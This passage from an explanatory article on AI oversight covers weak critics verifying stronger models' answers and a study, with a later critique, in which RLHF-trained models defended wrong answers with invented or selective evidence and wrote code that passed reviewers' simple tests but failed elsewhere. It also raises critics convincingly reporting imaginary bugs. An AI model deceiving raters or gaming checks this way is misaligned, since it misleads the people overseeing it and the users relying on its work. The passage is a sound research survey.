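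For a weaker critic, accepting or rejecting finished work is harder than giving advice. *Variation in Verification* found that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators' answers often contain contradictions, while strong generators tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

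Acceptance by Qwen2.5-72B would multiply the odds that an answer from Qwen3-32B is right by only about 1.2, even if Qwen2.5-72B never rejected a right answer. For Llama's answers, the factor would be about 3.1. The two Qwen models are related and may miss the same errors, which may explain some of the difference, but nearly all the critics in the study showed the same pattern.

A more capable critic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the hardest mathematics problems, the critics' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even as they got better at solving problems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their accuracy. A stronger critic may therefore find more of the generator's errors overall but share more of those that remain.

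### Generators that learn to persuade

Developers also use people's ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, both can earn the same reward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models to win human approval can make their mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human judgment. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often. In one of the two story experiments, the share of wrong answers that people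 accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

People reported that the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The models' programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests reviewers wrote, even when they failed on other inputs.

A later examination of the code casts doubt on how much these results reveal about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the reward model for the story questions never received the stories. The generator received only a short opening section, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The generator therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer. The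 programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model showed no sign of gaining reward while becoming less accurate. The original effect didn't return even when they went back to the shortened stories, so it may also have depended on the older model. They didn't repeat the other story experiment, retrain the programming model or run a new study with people.

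They still accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. Their criticism also doesn't settle what happens when the supervisor really lacks the information needed to judge, which may be the case when the system is more capable than its supervisors. The generator might then know the right answer, unlike the one in the original experiment, but the reward could still favour whichever answer sounds better.

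A critic trained on human preferences could also learn to report imaginary bugs convincingly, because such reports may earn high ratings. The bugs planted to train CriticGPT reduced this risk by giving people a known fault to look for, but they help only with faults that a person can create and understand.
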